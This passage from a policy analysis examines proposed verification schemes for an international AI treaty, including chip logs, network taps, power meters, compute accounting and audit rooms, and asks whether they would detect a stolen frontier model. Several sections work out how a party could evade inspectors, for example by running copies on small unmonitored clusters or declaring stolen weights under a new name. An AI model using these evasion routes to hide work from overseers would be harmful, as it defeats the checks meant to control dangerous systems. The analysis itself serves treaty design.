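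The comparison also has to allow for changes developers make before using a model. They often round the weights to save memory or divide them among the chips differently, and either change produces new hashes. An honest owner would therefore have to record any such change as a final step in the transcript.

The certificates that Baker and colleagues propose come closest to logging every model that the chips load. The owner declares whether each job is training or inference and where in memory the weights are. The chip's system software then checks the declaration, or signs a log so that the verifier can check it later. Secure boot might also prevent the owner from skipping or deleting certificates. The certificates also cover training, so a verifier could look for models that had produced outputs but had no record of training. Scher and Thiergart describe a similar comparison to confirm that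 a model in use is the one that passed a safety test. They expected the method to take one to four years to develop.

A monitor that checks only whether a model's weights are changing would be less intrusive. Only training changes the weights, so such a monitor could in principle enforce a training limit without identifying anyone's model. Scher and Thiergart list the idea but do not know how it would work or how reliable it would be. The MIRI draft similarly recommends research on verifying a chip's location and its type of workload, "e.g., training, inference". A stolen model running unchanged would appear in such a log as ordinary inference.

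Fine-tuning changes the weights, so all the training logs would record it, but the methods have different rules about the initial weights. Liu and Sharma's verifier receives them, and with *OVIG* the customer publishes the initial model. Neither method establishes where that model came from, so a party could fine-tune a stolen model and produce a flawless record of every step. Shavit's rule is much stricter. It requires every run to start from random weights, so the party would also have to produce the history of the original training.

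Small jobs are difficult to find even if the chips log inference. If 16 of 100,000 chips ran a stolen model for a week, and each chip logged one snapshot every ten days, about eight of the 16 would log the stolen model. Inspectors would have to check about half of the 100,000 chips for a 99% chance of finding one of those snapshots. They could avoid this search if the chips sent their hashes directly to the verifier's server, but the verifier would still need transcripts or a list of known models to tell whose weights the hashes came from.

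## Checking declared workloads from outside the chip

A verifier can trust on-chip logs only as much as it trusts the chips that keep them, and the inspected party owns those chips. The verifier can instead install its own equipment around the chips and compare the equipment's measurements with the work the party has declared. Four of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared include such checks. *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, by Baker and colleagues, describes them at length and draws on interviews with 18 specialists in fields such as hardware security and machine learning.

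### Four claims to check

In this scheme, the party first declares its large AI jobs, including the models, data and code. The verifier then checks four claims, each of which needs its own evidence.

| Claim | Example of a violation | Main off-chip check |
|---|---|---|
| The declared work happened as declared | The party trained on different data from the data it listed | Re-running a sample; network taps |
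| The declared work has the required properties | An honestly declared model never passed a required safety test | Tests on a trusted cluster |
| Known sites did no large undeclared work | A site declares one job and runs two | Compute accounting; network taps |
| No large hidden sites exist | The party keeps a second data center secret | Tracking chips from the factory |

If all four claims are true, the party cannot have broken the rules on a large scale. A party that wants to cheat will choose whichever violation is hardest to detect, so three excellent checks are of little use if the fourth catches only one violation in ten. The equipment at a declared site helps check the first three claims. Finding hidden sites depends mostly on chip records, satellites and informants.

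Baker and colleagues use "large scale" to mean thousands of high-end chips working for several months. That is coarse compared with the MIRI draft's limit on training runs. Two thousand H100s running for two months at 40% of their half-precision peak would perform about 4 × 10²⁴ operations, four times that limit.

The framework also leaves out small deployments of frontier models, although Baker and colleagues acknowledge that these may also be dangerous. They think on-chip features and network taps might be precise enough to cover them. Power sensors probably would not be, because a small job could fall within their margin of error. A state running a few copies of a stolen model would therefore be outside the framework's scope.

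### Tapping the cables

Chips working on the same job exchange data constantly. A network tap copies the data passing through a cable, and its position determines how much the verifier can learn. The links between neighbouring chips, or between a chip and its memory, carry about a terabyte a second. Chipmakers keep much of this hardware proprietary and build the memory into the same package as the chip, so they would have to redesign the hardware to add a tap. The links between servers carry about a tenth as much data and use more open standards. They would be easier to tap, but the verifier would miss any traffic that stayed inside a server.

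Even the slower links would fill a one-terabyte drive in about ten seconds, so a tap can store only a random sample. The sample includes kernels, the short programs that tell a chip which calculations to perform. The verifier takes the sample to a trusted cluster, as in Shavit's design, and reruns some of the kernels to confirm what they do. It then has to check whether the logged kernels and data are consistent with the code the party declared. Nobody has yet solved this problem, but the verifier could predict the traffic from the declared code or try to reconstruct the code from the traffic. If the party encrypts the traffic between its chips, it would also have to share its decryption keys.

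### Metering the power and repeating the work

Power meters are much simpler. A chip draws more power when it is working, so a meter on each server's power supply can show how many hours the server was active. Seals and cameras would help reveal tampering, and inspectors could read the meters on site, as nuclear inspectors do with their own instruments.

A chip's power use is only a rough guide to how much it computed. The number of operations per unit of energy depends on the precision of the numbers, how often the chip fetches data from memory, its clock speed and its cooling. While training its Llama 3 model, Meta noticed that training speed varied by 1 to 2% with the time of day. A meter for every chip would reduce the error, but a treaty would need millions of them, and installing them might mean altering the servers. One meter per rack would be cheaper but less precise.

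The verifier checks whether a declared job took place by repeating a sample of it. For training, the verifier re-runs segments between saved checkpoints, much as Shavit proposed. For inference, it selects stored prompts, runs the declared model on them again and compares the answers.

An honest party's answers may still differ. Most language models choose some of their words at random, and chips can round the same sum differently. In a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each input to only some of its parts, the other requests in a batch can affect which parts handle a prompt. Baker and colleagues list six such obstacles and suggest a remedy for each, such as recording the random numbers and repeating whole batches.

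The operator must keep the prompts and answers until the verifier has had a chance to choose among them. This is a small burden. Baker and colleagues calculate that an H100 running a model with 70 billion weights can process at most about 57 kilobytes of text a second, while an ordinary solid-state drive can store about 7 gigabytes a second.

Some work on AI chips has nothing to do with AI. If a party says it is simulating the weather, the verifier needs a separate way to check the simulation, unless the party moves it to other types of chip. The verifier can also judge whether the claim is plausible, since a large AI company that claimed to spend $1 billion of computing on weather forecasts would look suspicious.

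### Adding up the hours

Re-running can show that a declared job took place, but not that the party declared all its jobs. For that, the verifier uses compute accounting, which compares the work a site could have done with the work the party declared. The simplest version assumes that the party ran its declared jobs efficiently:

chip-hours explained = declared operations ÷ (peak operations per chip-hour × share of the peak reached in practice)

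In this example, all numbers are invented except the H100's half-precision peak of about 3.56 × 10¹⁸ operations an hour. A site has 10,000 H100s. Over 30 days, the party declares a training run of 8 × 10²³ operations and inference totalling 4 × 10²⁴ operations. The verifier assumes the chips reach 40% of their peak in training and 20% in inference.

| Item | Chip-hours |
|---|---|
| Capacity: 10,000 chips for 720 hours | 7.20 million |
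| Idle, according to the power meters | 0.20 million |
| Active | 7.00 million |
| Explained by the declared training | 0.56 million |
| Explained by the declared inference | 5.62 million |
| Unexplained | 0.82 million |

About 12% of the active time remains unexplained, which is equivalent to 1,140 chips running for a month. Those chips would perform about 1.2 × 10²⁴ operations if they were used for training at 40% of their peak, enough to break the MIRI ban. They could instead run about 70 copies of a one-terabyte model, at 16 chips per copy.

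But the party may have done nothing wrong. If its chips ran inference at 17.5% of their peak instead of 20%, the declared inference would have taken 6.42 million chip-hours, leaving almost no remainder. Real chips run at anywhere from below 1% to around 90% of their peak, depending on the work and the software. The verifier will accuse honest operators if it assumes very high efficiency, and will leave room for hidden jobs if it assumes low efficiency. Baker and colleagues suggest that the verifier could give honest operators technical help to reach the assumed efficiency, perhaps for a fee, since the operators would save money.

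The verifier could also estimate the number of operations from the energy the chips used. This works better for inference than for training, because chips in training often repeat a calculation to avoid fetching an earlier result from memory, and so perform more operations than the declared job seems to need. Another version uses the detailed pattern of power draw and data traffic over time. The verifier runs the declared job on similar hardware to learn the expected pattern, then looks for hours that do not match it.

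None of these methods is very precise. Baker and colleagues think off-chip checks are best suited to agreements that can tolerate a sizeable margin of error. They expect these checks to be most useful in a treaty's early years, because as algorithms improve, the same amount of unaccounted-for computation will be enough for more dangerous work.

### Telling training from inference

A treaty that bans large training runs but allows inference may not need to identify every job. Scher and colleagues would first establish whether chips are training new models or running existing ones, and the traffic between the chips can help distinguish the two. In training, different groups of chips process different data and repeatedly combine their adjustments to the weights. Each exchange can be about as large as the model itself. In inference, a group of chips that holds a whole copy of the model exchanges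 little except text with the rest of the data center.

The MIRI draft would let the treaty's technical body limit the bandwidth between chips so that the chips could run a model but not train a large one. The body could also limit the chips' speed or the precision of their calculations. Five of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare would limit bandwidth or how quickly messages travel.

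An informal analysis, *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?*, considers how low a bandwidth limit could go. Google was processing 480 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) a month with computing capacity equal to roughly 3 million H100s. For a rack equal to 100 H100s, that is about 6,000 tokens, or 20 kilobytes of text, a second, so the analysis suggests a cap of around 100 kilobytes a second per rack. Moving a terabyte of weights at that speed would take nearly four months, compared with 2.5 seconds over the fast cables between server racks, which carry about 400 gigabytes a second.

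A cap this low would also hinder honest operators who needed to load a model, so the analysis proposes a separate fast channel for models on an approved list. If inspectors also kept storage devices out of the building, a party with a stolen model would have to load it through the fast channel, where the verifier could compare it with the list, or spend months loading it under the cap.

Reinforcement learning makes the distinction between training and inference much less clear. The model attempts a task many times, software scores the attempts, and the developer uses the scores to adjust the weights. Generating the attempts is inference and takes up a large share of the computing, so traffic measurements could show mostly inference during what the MIRI draft defines as a training run. Developers could also adopt training methods that need less communication.

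For these reasons, the analysis concludes that bandwidth limits might hardly slow training by themselves. It calls for at least one of three stronger measures:

- accounting for more than 95% of a site's computation
- erasing the servers' memory every few minutes
- re-running outputs so exactly that less than 0.01% of the traffic could carry anything undeclared

The unexplained 12% in the invented example would fail the first test. The author guesses that any one of these measures would delay developers by at least a year, unless AI was already speeding up the research. No known prototype met these standards, but the author later became more optimistic and expected some prototypes within months.

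Verifiers can also look for signs of training in measurements such as power, temperature and memory use. Hausenloy and Li have demonstrated an AI inspector that classifies jobs from such data. Baker and colleagues consider this kind of classification too coarse to establish any of their four claims. Such a classifier would correctly label a stolen model's workload as inference, which wouldn't help a verifier find the model. Scher and colleagues warn that confirming nobody is creating a new model is much easier than confirming nobody is using an existing one dangerously.

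### Two designs from 2026

The most developed recent designs come from Naci Cankaya, an AI verification researcher, and several colleagues. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) describes a gateway for the cables that connect a data center to the outside world. The gateway hashes everything that enters or leaves and sends only the hashes to the verifier, while the operator keeps the original data. The verifier can later choose a hash and demand the data behind it.

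The gateway is meant to stop the operator from getting the results of undeclared work out of the building without leaving a record. It would not prevent the work itself. If one record in a thousand were false, checking 3,200 at random would give about a 96% chance of finding at least one false record, however much traffic the site handled.

Two rival states would probably never agree on a processor that both could trust. Researchers have shown that a manufacturer can sabotage a chip by changing the chemical treatment of its silicon, without visibly changing its layout. The gateway avoids this problem by using optical splitters, simple glass components with no electronics. They give both sides a copy of the same signal, so the operator can recompute every hash the verifier's equipment sends and confirm that the hashes contain nothing else. The gateway also overwrites parts of the network traffic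 that could hide a message, using random numbers that both sides help generate.

*A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* (Cankaya, 2026), a working draft, adds the later steps. It proposes placing taps around groups of a few hundred chips. The operator would store the traffic and list what each part contains, such as an answer to a user or a file download. When the verifier selects some hashes, the operator would bring the matching data into a sealed audit room inside its own data center.

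The room contains computers belonging to the operator, the verifier and a third party. Each party's computers rebuild the files, compare them with the hashes and repeat the computation. Software then checks whether the job was training or inference, whether the model is on an approved list and whether the use was allowed. If all the computers agree, a short verdict leaves the room.

Many of the parts already exist. The German stock exchange operator Deutsche Börse, for example, has used 60 specialised devices to capture and timestamp its network traffic in Frankfurt. But nobody has built the whole system, and several parts are still missing:

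- The device that cleans the traffic exists only as a reprogrammed commercial switch, while a treaty would probably need one with fixed circuits.
- Researchers don't know exactly what traffic enters and leaves an AI data center, so the cost estimates are uncertain.
- Engineers are still testing whether optical splitters work on the fastest links.
- Nobody has demonstrated a timing test that can tell whether data is in one server's memory or another's.

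Cankaya would check inference first and rely on audits of finished models until training checks are ready. Training is harder to check because the chips exchange much more data and a repeated run may not match the original exactly. One reader objected that requiring exact repetition would make operators freeze nearly all their software, which would drive serious work to unmonitored chips. Cankaya replied that common inference software already gives repeatable results, and the reader accepted this for inference but not for training. The objection still seems reasonable for the largest runs. Cankaya demonstrated exact repetition only for inference, on a model with about 4 billion weights.

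False alarms are another problem, especially if AI inspectors have to judge whether somebody used a model for a forbidden purpose. If the verifier made 10,000 checks a day and 1% gave a false alarm, it would have 100 false alarms to investigate daily and might soon begin to ignore them.

Zero-knowledge proofs could eventually replace the audit room. One system took 803 seconds on a single GPU to prove one pass through a model with 13 billion weights. At that rate, 100 GPUs could produce about 11,000 proofs a day. Cankaya calculates that if none of these proofs failed, a verifier could be 95% confident that less than 0.028% of the inference on a fleet of 200,000 GPUs broke the rules.

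This is an impressive result for so few checks, but 0.028% of 200,000 chips is still 56 chips. If those were H100s, they could run three copies of a one-terabyte model.

### Keeping the weights secret

To repeat a job, the verifier's equipment needs the model's weights and often its code and users' data. A system for controlling dangerous models could therefore become another way for them to leak.

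Baker and colleagues propose that the verifier supply and guard the computers in the trusted cluster, while the inspected party controls the room around them. The inspected party could then search people for storage devices as they leave, block radio signals and read every outgoing message. CIVET is a precedent from arms control. It analysed radiation measurements from nuclear warheads but showed inspectors only whether a warhead had passed.

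A short verdict cannot carry much information. The verifier's computers could leak one bit by deliberately causing a fault, so Cankaya proposes an agreed limit on the number of faults. A terabyte of weights is 8 trillion bits, too many to leak this way, but a few bits might reveal whether a particular secret appears in the data. The weights are in more danger from a person who takes a copy out or from an undetected connection.

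Every audit room is another place where weights could be stolen. If each data center has its own room, the weights never have to leave the site, but there are many rooms to guard. A few shared rooms would be easier to guard, but operators would have to send their weights off-site. Cankaya leaves the choice open.

The MIRI draft creates a further risk by requiring parties to give the technical body, on request, saved copies of the model, including the finished version, from any training run large enough to need approval. The draft forbids inspectors to remove data or storage devices from the site and promises robust security, but it leaves the details of monitoring to an annex. The added risk would be fairly small if the technical body could only examine the copies on site. But if it kept copies from several countries at its own offices, it would be an obvious target for spies.

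Most of these copies would be of fairly modest models, since the draft bans training above 10²⁴ operations, with approved exceptions. The strongest models would usually be ones trained before the treaty. The rule on saved copies would not normally apply to them, but a separate article allows the technical body to have declared workloads re-run. If a party used its best older model at a declared site, that model's weights might have to be included in the audit.

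Users' prompts need protection too, since they can include medical records or state secrets. Baker and colleagues suggest that operators could delete prompts after a few days if the checks found nothing wrong, or that large customers could keep their own records and produce them on request. Small customers might be exempt, though this would make the checks less precise.

Verification could also make some thefts harder. If a site's outgoing traffic all had to match declared work, sending a terabyte of weights over the network would create a very large discrepancy. Researchers have already looked for weights hidden in a model's answers by re-running the computation. Whether a treaty would make theft more or less likely overall depends on how secure the data centers already were and how well the parties guarded the audit rooms.

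### When the declaration and the measurements disagree

Off-chip checks record a possible violation when the declared work does not match what was observed. This can happen when the operator fails to produce the data behind a hash, a repeated job gives a different result, or the declared jobs leave too many chip-hours unexplained.

A mismatch could result from a false declaration, faulty equipment or a paperwork mistake. Baker and colleagues would have the verifier ask for an explanation before moving to a focused investigation, closer monitoring or a temporary shutdown. Cankaya's draft leaves the procedure to later negotiations.

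Whether these checks would detect a stolen model depends largely on what the party running it declares. If the party declared one of its own models instead, rerunning a job would produce outputs that didn't match the recorded ones. If it declared nothing, the work would add to the unexplained chip-hours, though a few copies might use too few to notice. But if it declared the stolen weights under a new name, the outputs would match and the chip-hours would add up, so the checks would find nothing wrong unless the treaty also had a list of approved models.

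## Which designs would register a party that took the model instead of training it

Suppose that a treaty is in force and a party gets hold of a frontier model that someone else trained. The model in this example is hypothetical. Its weights take up 1 terabyte, like those of the top open models, and its developer spent 10²⁶ operations on training it, more than Anthropic used for most of the Claude models it released in 2026. The party could then do any of the following:

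- run the model at a declared site, on registered chips
- run it on 16 H100s, the most that the MIRI draft leaves unmonitored
- run it on 1,000 H100s at a hidden site
- fine-tune it
- do any of these things without having joined the treaty

The table lists the record, if any, that each design would produce. The fine-tuning column assumes that the fine-tuning happens at a declared site. A record of chips or of an ordinary inference job does not show that a party has a stolen model, because the party could have produced the same record without one.

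| Design | Declared site | 16 permitted chips | 1,000 hidden chips | Fine-tuning | Outside the treaty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip registry alone | Chips, but no model | None | A gap in the sales totals | None | Past chip sales |
| MIRI draft | An inference job that looks lawful | None | Undeclared chips, if found | A report, above 10²² FLOP | Intelligence reports |
| Shavit, training snapshots | None | None | None | Snapshots without a full history | None |
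| Shavit, with inference snapshots | Snapshots without a history | The same, if inspectors sample those chips | None, unless inspectors recover the chips | Snapshots without a full history | None |
| Scher and Thiergart, job registry | Whatever name the owner enters | None | None | Whatever the owner enters | None |
| Scher and Thiergart, workload signatures | An unfamiliar pattern of chip activity | None | None | An unfamiliar pattern | None |
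| Baker and colleagues, verified histories | A model without a history, if use is large | None | Undeclared chips, if found | A history with no beginning, if the run is large | None |
| Cankaya, approved list | An alarm, if the model is not on the list | None | None | An alarm when the altered model runs | None |
| Informants and intelligence | Possible | Possible, but few people know | Possible | Possible | The main source |

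### Why a declared site may not help

Under the MIRI draft, a stolen model would look ordinary even at a declared site, where inspectors have their best view. Scher and colleagues give "running old models" as an example of permitted work. Under Article VII, monitoring is meant to ensure that nobody uses the chips for prohibited activities, and the article's example is large-scale training. An inspector could watch the stolen model run for a year, confirm that its weights never changed and that the reruns matched, and correctly report that the site had followed the training rules.

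One sentence in the draft deals with other people's models. It is in Article XIII, which lets the technical body test models, and it provides that parties "will not gain access to AI models they did not train" unless the owner agrees. In context, this protects developers whose models are being tested. A lawyer could read it as a general ban on theft, but the draft attaches no declaration or inspection to it. It is also hard to reconcile with Article X, which requires the technical body to pass everything it receives to Washington and Beijing unfiltered.

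Arms control treaties often ban transfers as well as production, and Scher and colleagues quote several that do. The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty bars nuclear states from handing over weapons or helping other states to "manufacture or otherwise acquire" them. The treaties on chemical weapons and blinding lasers forbid transfers too. Scher and colleagues consider their own Article I stronger than the nuclear treaty's, because parties must also help, or at least not hinder, efforts to stop anyone else from building superintelligence. But it is weaker on finished models, because the draft's transfer rules apply only to chips, chip-making machines and restricted research. Read literally, they require a party to give 14 days' notice before moving a single AI chip to another building, but the same party could send a frontier model to an ally without telling anyone.

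An origin check matches a model in use to a recorded training run or an approved transfer, so at a declared site it would register a model that was stolen or transferred without approval. Baker and colleagues imply such a check, because their verifier confirms the declared history of each large model. They want it mainly for enforcing safety rules. For example, the verifier might need to know whether someone trained away a model's safeguards, making it easy to misuse.

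A party running the stolen model on thousands of chips would have to explain where the model came from. If the party declared no training run, the verifier would notice that the model had no training history. If it invented a run, the verifier could rerun parts of it and compare it with the party's past chip use. At 40% of peak speed, training the example model takes about 70 million H100-hours. A site with 5,000 H100s provides only 44 million H100-hours a year, so a party with no other chips would have needed to use all of them for training for at least 19 months.

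The party's best excuse would be that it trained the model before the treaty took effect, when nobody was logging chip use, so the verifier would have no records to check. Many honest developers would also lack records that a treaty inspector could verify. This gap is serious because, under a treaty that stops frontier training, nearly every strong model in use will predate the treaty.

The other limitation is that small exceptions may go undetected. For example, Baker and colleagues say that a rule covering 90% of a frontier model's training data would be within their scope, but a rule covering all of it might not be. If the party used only 100 of its 5,000 chips for the stolen model, it could run six copies, and that 2% of chip-hours might well fall within the verifier's margin of error.

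Shavit's optional snapshots of inference could cover smaller jobs, since every logged snapshot would have to match a training transcript. But they would have the same problem with old models. An honest site running a model from 2025 would fail the test, and the verifier would soon have to grant so many exemptions that a thief could probably claim one.

Cankaya's design checks whether a model is on an approved list. This would work well against a model that nobody may run, but much less well against a thief who had copied a rival's best commercial model, because that model would probably already be on the list. The list shows which models may be run, but a verifier looking for stolen or transferred models also needs to know who may run each one. Barnett, who mentions approved lists as one way to control inference, also describes them as lists of models that are not dangerous.

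Scher and Thiergart suggest a less direct method. Inspectors would briefly see a site's code while measuring its power use and network traffic, to learn what each approved job looks like from outside. After that they would only take the measurements, asking to see the code again if the pattern changed. Swapping in a stolen model of a different size or design would probably change the pattern. Scher and Thiergart think this method could be ready in under two years, but they do not know how finely the patterns would distinguish one model from another. If the party declared the stolen model as a new job, the inspectors would look at the code, see a model doing inference and add its pattern to the approved ones without learning who had trained it.

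### One copy on sixteen chips

Sixteen H100s have 1,280 gigabytes of memory, so the example model fits with 280 gigabytes to spare. The next table compares this permitted cluster with a hidden site of 1,000 chips. It assumes 16 chips per copy of the model and a speed of about 9.9 × 10¹⁴ operations per second per chip, derived from the MIRI draft's assumption.

| | 16 H100s | 1,000 H100s |
|---|---|---|
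| Memory | 1,280 gigabytes | 80,000 gigabytes |
| Copies of the model | 1 | 62 |
| Time to train the model (10²⁶ FLOP) | About 200 years | About 3 years |
| Time to reach the MIRI training ban (10²⁴ FLOP) | 2 years | 12 days |

The 200 years are, if anything, an underestimate. During ordinary training, a developer stores the weights along with adjustments and running averages, which together typically take about 16 bytes per weight. If each weight of the finished model takes one byte, the model has a trillion weights, and training it would need about 16 terabytes of memory, the capacity of about 200 H100s. The permitted cluster has less memory than that, so it would have to move data in and out constantly, which would slow training.

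Scher and colleagues set the limits on speed and memory with training in mind and wanted to avoid catching hobbyists, and the limits are sensible for those purposes. Partly by bad luck, today's top open models fall just below them.

The example leaves out several practical factors, including the working memory a model needs for the text it is handling. The 280 spare gigabytes have to hold this memory for every conversation at once. Agents that work for hours on long documents need much more of it than a chatbot answering short questions.

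Speed is the next constraint. A model that uses all of its trillion weights performs roughly two trillion operations for each token, which is a word or piece of a word. If the chips reach 20% of their half-precision peak, a figure Scher and Thiergart use as an illustration for inference, 16 H100s can produce about 1,600 tokens a second. That is around 100 million words a day, or about 30 simultaneous sessions at 50 tokens a second each. One copy of the weights can therefore serve many users or run many agents at once. Output would be slower if few requests arrived together, and faster if the model used only some of its weights for each token.

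Larger models would be harder for the acquirer to run. A model of 2 terabytes would not fit, and the leading closed models may be at least that big. The acquirer could store each weight less precisely, which would reduce quality somewhat, or split the model in half between two buildings. For each token, the first half would send the second a list of perhaps 16,000 numbers, so a speed of 1,600 tokens a second would need a connection of only about 0.4 gigabits a second, well under the MIRI draft's limit of 25 gigabits between separate clusters. The arrangement would still be illegal, because the draft also counts chips as one cluster if they work on a job together. But neither half would be on the register, so inspectors would have to learn of the connection from somebody who knew about it.

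A party with a ten-terabyte model would need at least eight such clusters working together, so a treaty with the 16-chip limit would hinder it much more than it would a party with the model in the example.

### Sixty-two copies at a hidden site

A site with 1,000 undeclared H100s breaks the MIRI draft whatever it runs, but it might go undetected. Scher and colleagues expect data centers with 100,000 chips to be easy to find and those with 10,000 to be relatively easy, but they consider it unclear how easily one with 1,000 could be found.

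An acquirer can choose a size from the difficult end of that range much more easily than a party that has to train its own model. Training the example model in 100 days would take about 11,700 H100s, just above the size at which outside researchers think satellites become useful. An acquirer with a stolen copy and 1,000 chips could start running the model on the first day. At the speeds in the previous example, its 62 copies could handle nearly 2,000 sessions at once.

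If inspectors found the site, their report would probably be about chips. The MIRI draft allows a challenge inspection on credible information about "dangerous AI activities", which it defines as activities that substantially raise the risk of somebody creating superintelligence. Concealed chips qualify through the draft's other articles, but using somebody else's model to design missiles might not. The inspectors would therefore be looking for undeclared hardware, and they would arrive after a delay in which the operators could erase the model.

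Unlike the 16 permitted chips, the hidden site is at least a violation the verifier can punish, and that may deter a cautious government. A party that needs only a few copies can avoid this risk by running each one on a permitted cluster in a separate building, with no connection between the clusters.

### Fine-tuning the stolen copy

Fine-tuning is the most visible thing an acquirer could do with the model. Under the MIRI draft, once a run at a declared site exceeded 10²² FLOP, inspectors could see the code, the data and the altered weights. But they would check the code against a list of permitted techniques, and ordinary fine-tuning of a stolen model could pass.

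On 16 permitted chips, the party could train for about a week without reporting anything. For the example model, 10²² FLOP is enough to train on about 1.7 billion tokens. Memory would limit the party more than the treaty would, since adjusting all the weights in the usual way would take the 200 chips mentioned above. The party could instead freeze the model and train a small set of extra weights, a common method that needs less memory. That may be enough to remove the model's safeguards or teach it a style of work, but probably not to make it much more capable in general.

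Shavit's main design is better than the MIRI draft at detecting a stolen model, because it requires every training run to start from random weights, and a thief would not have the model's full training history back to that point. Even a small job could expose the theft if inspectors happened to sample one of the chips that ran it.

The MIRI draft is oddly harsher on fine-tuning a stolen model than on running it. Under Article II, anyone who carries out unauthorised AI development above the training limits is presumed to be trying to create superintelligence. A party that fine-tuned the stolen model with 2 × 10²³ FLOP would therefore face the treaty's gravest accusation. The presumption would not apply if the party ran 60 unaltered copies at a declared site for a year.

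An acquirer can also avoid fine-tuning and improve the model through prompting, which does not count as training and so creates no training record. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that someone could discover prompting methods that make an old model perform much better on an important test, and they give this as a reason for the technical body to keep studying old models.

### An acquirer outside the treaty

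None of the designs would put inspectors in a state that never joined. The MIRI draft relies on denying such a state new chips, but 16 chips bought before the treaty would be enough to run one copy of the example model. Treaty members might know from old sales records that the state had the chips, but they would need an informant, an intercepted message or access to the state's computers to learn what was running on them. The draft encourages members to share this kind of work but does not require it.

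Scher and colleagues point out that a non-party could also rent chips located in a member state, which their export rules would not stop. Inspectors would monitor those chips for breaches of the training limits, so a customer who uploaded a stolen model and only ran it would look like any other customer. Scher and colleagues say that members could also ban non-parties from renting chips or from using members' models online.

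A state that leaves the treaty must first help the others certify that it can no longer deploy dangerous systems, including any above the treaty's thresholds. Read literally, this requirement would cover the example model, but the certification is based on removing or disabling the state's covered clusters and chip-making equipment. A set of 16 chips is not a covered cluster, so the state could still run the model on one after losing every large data center.

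The draft treaty allows military force only against activities aimed at developing or deploying superintelligence. A non-party that used a stolen frontier model for espionage would be a serious problem for its neighbours, but they could not easily justify a strike under the treaty.

### Stolen models and shared models

The victim of a theft may notice the intrusion or the outgoing data. The victim's government then has good reason to alert the verifier and supply a hash or a copy of the weights for comparison. The job registry that Scher and Thiergart describe is a poor defence against theft, because the owner of the chips supplies its entries and a thief has good reason to lie. Methods that compare the weights with somebody else's records are much more promising.

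When one ally openly gives a model to another, nobody complains. The supplier can hand over the training transcript with the weights, and the recipient can then pass any check that only requires a matching history. But the recipient may have no reason to hide anything. If the transfer is legal, the recipient's operators can enter the model's real name in the job registry, and the verifier will know that a second state is running it. The registry, though the weakest design against a thief, could therefore work quite well for transfers between allies.

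This depends on the allies being willing to let others know about the transfer. If they wanted to keep it secret, the supplier could help the recipient deceive the verifier, which no victim of theft would do. For instance, it might provide the training transcript and let the recipient claim that the two states had trained the model together. The verifier would then have to notice that the recorded training took place at one state's data center while the model was running at the other's. Baker and colleagues would give the verifier a way to confirm the training record, but that record would not show whether the model's current user was entitled to it.

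Whether a model was stolen or shared also affects what a verifier can reasonably object to. Stealing a model is a hostile act under almost any agreement, but sharing one with an ally may be lawful, as it is in the MIRI draft. A rival could be just as alarmed by sharing as by theft, since the recipient ends up with the same capability.

### What the drafters concede

Scher and colleagues write that their framework "focuses on preventing training" and that controls on inference would have to be more invasive. They say many AI companies already monitor how customers use their models, for example to catch attempts to make biological weapons, but they are unsure how thorough this monitoring is. It would miss a stolen copy, because the thief would not be running the model through the company.

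Scher and Thiergart list strong security for weights among the measures that governments must start early, and add that it "may be the only chance to monitor inference". To monitor how people use a model, the verifier must first know about every running copy. Scher and Thiergart think the most promising way to ensure this is to keep the weights in the data center where the developer trained them, or in very few places, and watch those closely. The security would also have to withstand the state that operates the data center. They estimate that such security would take one to five years.

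That approach prevents acquisition but gives a verifier little information about a copy that has already got out. Scher and Thiergart also consider restricting almost all of the world's AI chips to approved models. They think this might be possible, though very difficult, if running a dangerous model took more than about 64 advanced chips, but the model in the example needs only 16.

Barnett is the most pessimistic of the three about copies. Even tamper-proof logs kept throughout training might not make deletion verifiable, because a developer could recover the weights from physical traces such as a chip's power use, much more easily than an outsider could. Someone could also have taken the weights off-site before monitoring began. Barnett thinks it very likely that a leaked, catastrophically dangerous model could run on an unmonitored cluster.

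If inspectors caught a party with a stolen model and the party erased it, they could confirm that particular disks were empty, but they could never confirm that the party had kept no other copy. The verifier would therefore have no technical basis for later clearing that party.

All three papers come from MIRI, so their agreement is not independent confirmation. Still, these are admissions by people who support the treaty, and the arithmetic leads to the same conclusion.

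### Is there a dangerous model to steal?

The drafters' case for leaving inference alone depends on no dangerous model existing to be stolen when the treaty takes effect. Scher and colleagues wrote that, as of August 2025, existing models did not obviously seem capable enough that using them would bring superintelligence much closer. Scher and Thiergart were more tentative in 2024, hoping that dangerous models did not yet exist and that anyone who wanted one would first need a large training run.

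Barnett defines a catastrophically dangerous model broadly, as one that could cause a catastrophe directly, could substantially help somebody develop another model that could, or could be modified to do either. This is a demanding standard for the drafters' own premise, because a model can fail it by being good at AI research, even if it can't hurt anybody itself.

The premise could fail first in AI research. Scher and colleagues cite independent experts whose median estimates for when AI will be able to automate that research range from 2028 to 2033, and Barnett writes that companies are racing to build such AI. A treaty that took several years to negotiate could come too late.

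A stolen model could matter even if it automated only part of research. Suppose it could only choose experiments, but chose them twice as efficiently as the best human experts. That skill would be valuable to a state with few chips, because 1,000 chips directed by the model would achieve about as much as 2,000 directed by the experts. Better training methods found this way would reduce the computing needed to train the next model, which would weaken the limits on training. A party could steal a model, run it without breaking any limit, and use it to find a way to train a stronger model on hardware the treaty does not restrict.

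Cyberattacks are a separate problem, because a model could be good at them without bringing superintelligence any closer. Scher and colleagues think AI systems will probably be able to attack critical computer networks before anyone has used AI to harden all of those networks. A thief could also train away the safeguards that stop ordinary customers from using a model for cyberattacks.

Running costs would be little obstacle. Sixteen H100s bought for $500,000 and used for three years cost about $19 an hour, not counting electricity. If the example model could carry out such attacks, an attack that used the whole permitted cluster for a day would cost about $460 in chip time.

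The drafters' August 2025 judgement does not settle this question because it concerns only progress towards superintelligence. A model could meet that standard and still be dangerous if a hostile state obtained it.

Barnett, writing in 2026, still accepts the premise for existing models, but adds that the more capable models now being built could soon be catastrophically dangerous. There may be no clear sign when a model becomes that dangerous.

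The premise may have been reasonable in August 2025, but it is a weak basis for a treaty that could be years away, because it has to hold when the treaty takes effect and the drafters cannot know in advance whether it will.

A late treaty would still help, because stopping larger training runs would limit how capable a model anyone could steal, and a 2026 model would be less dangerous in a thief's hands than a 2030 model. But the drafters could no longer justify leaving inference uncontrolled by saying that no dangerous models exist. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that if a model that could cause catastrophic harm through inference already exists, governments must control inference as well as training.

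## Changes that would bring acquired models into view, and their costs

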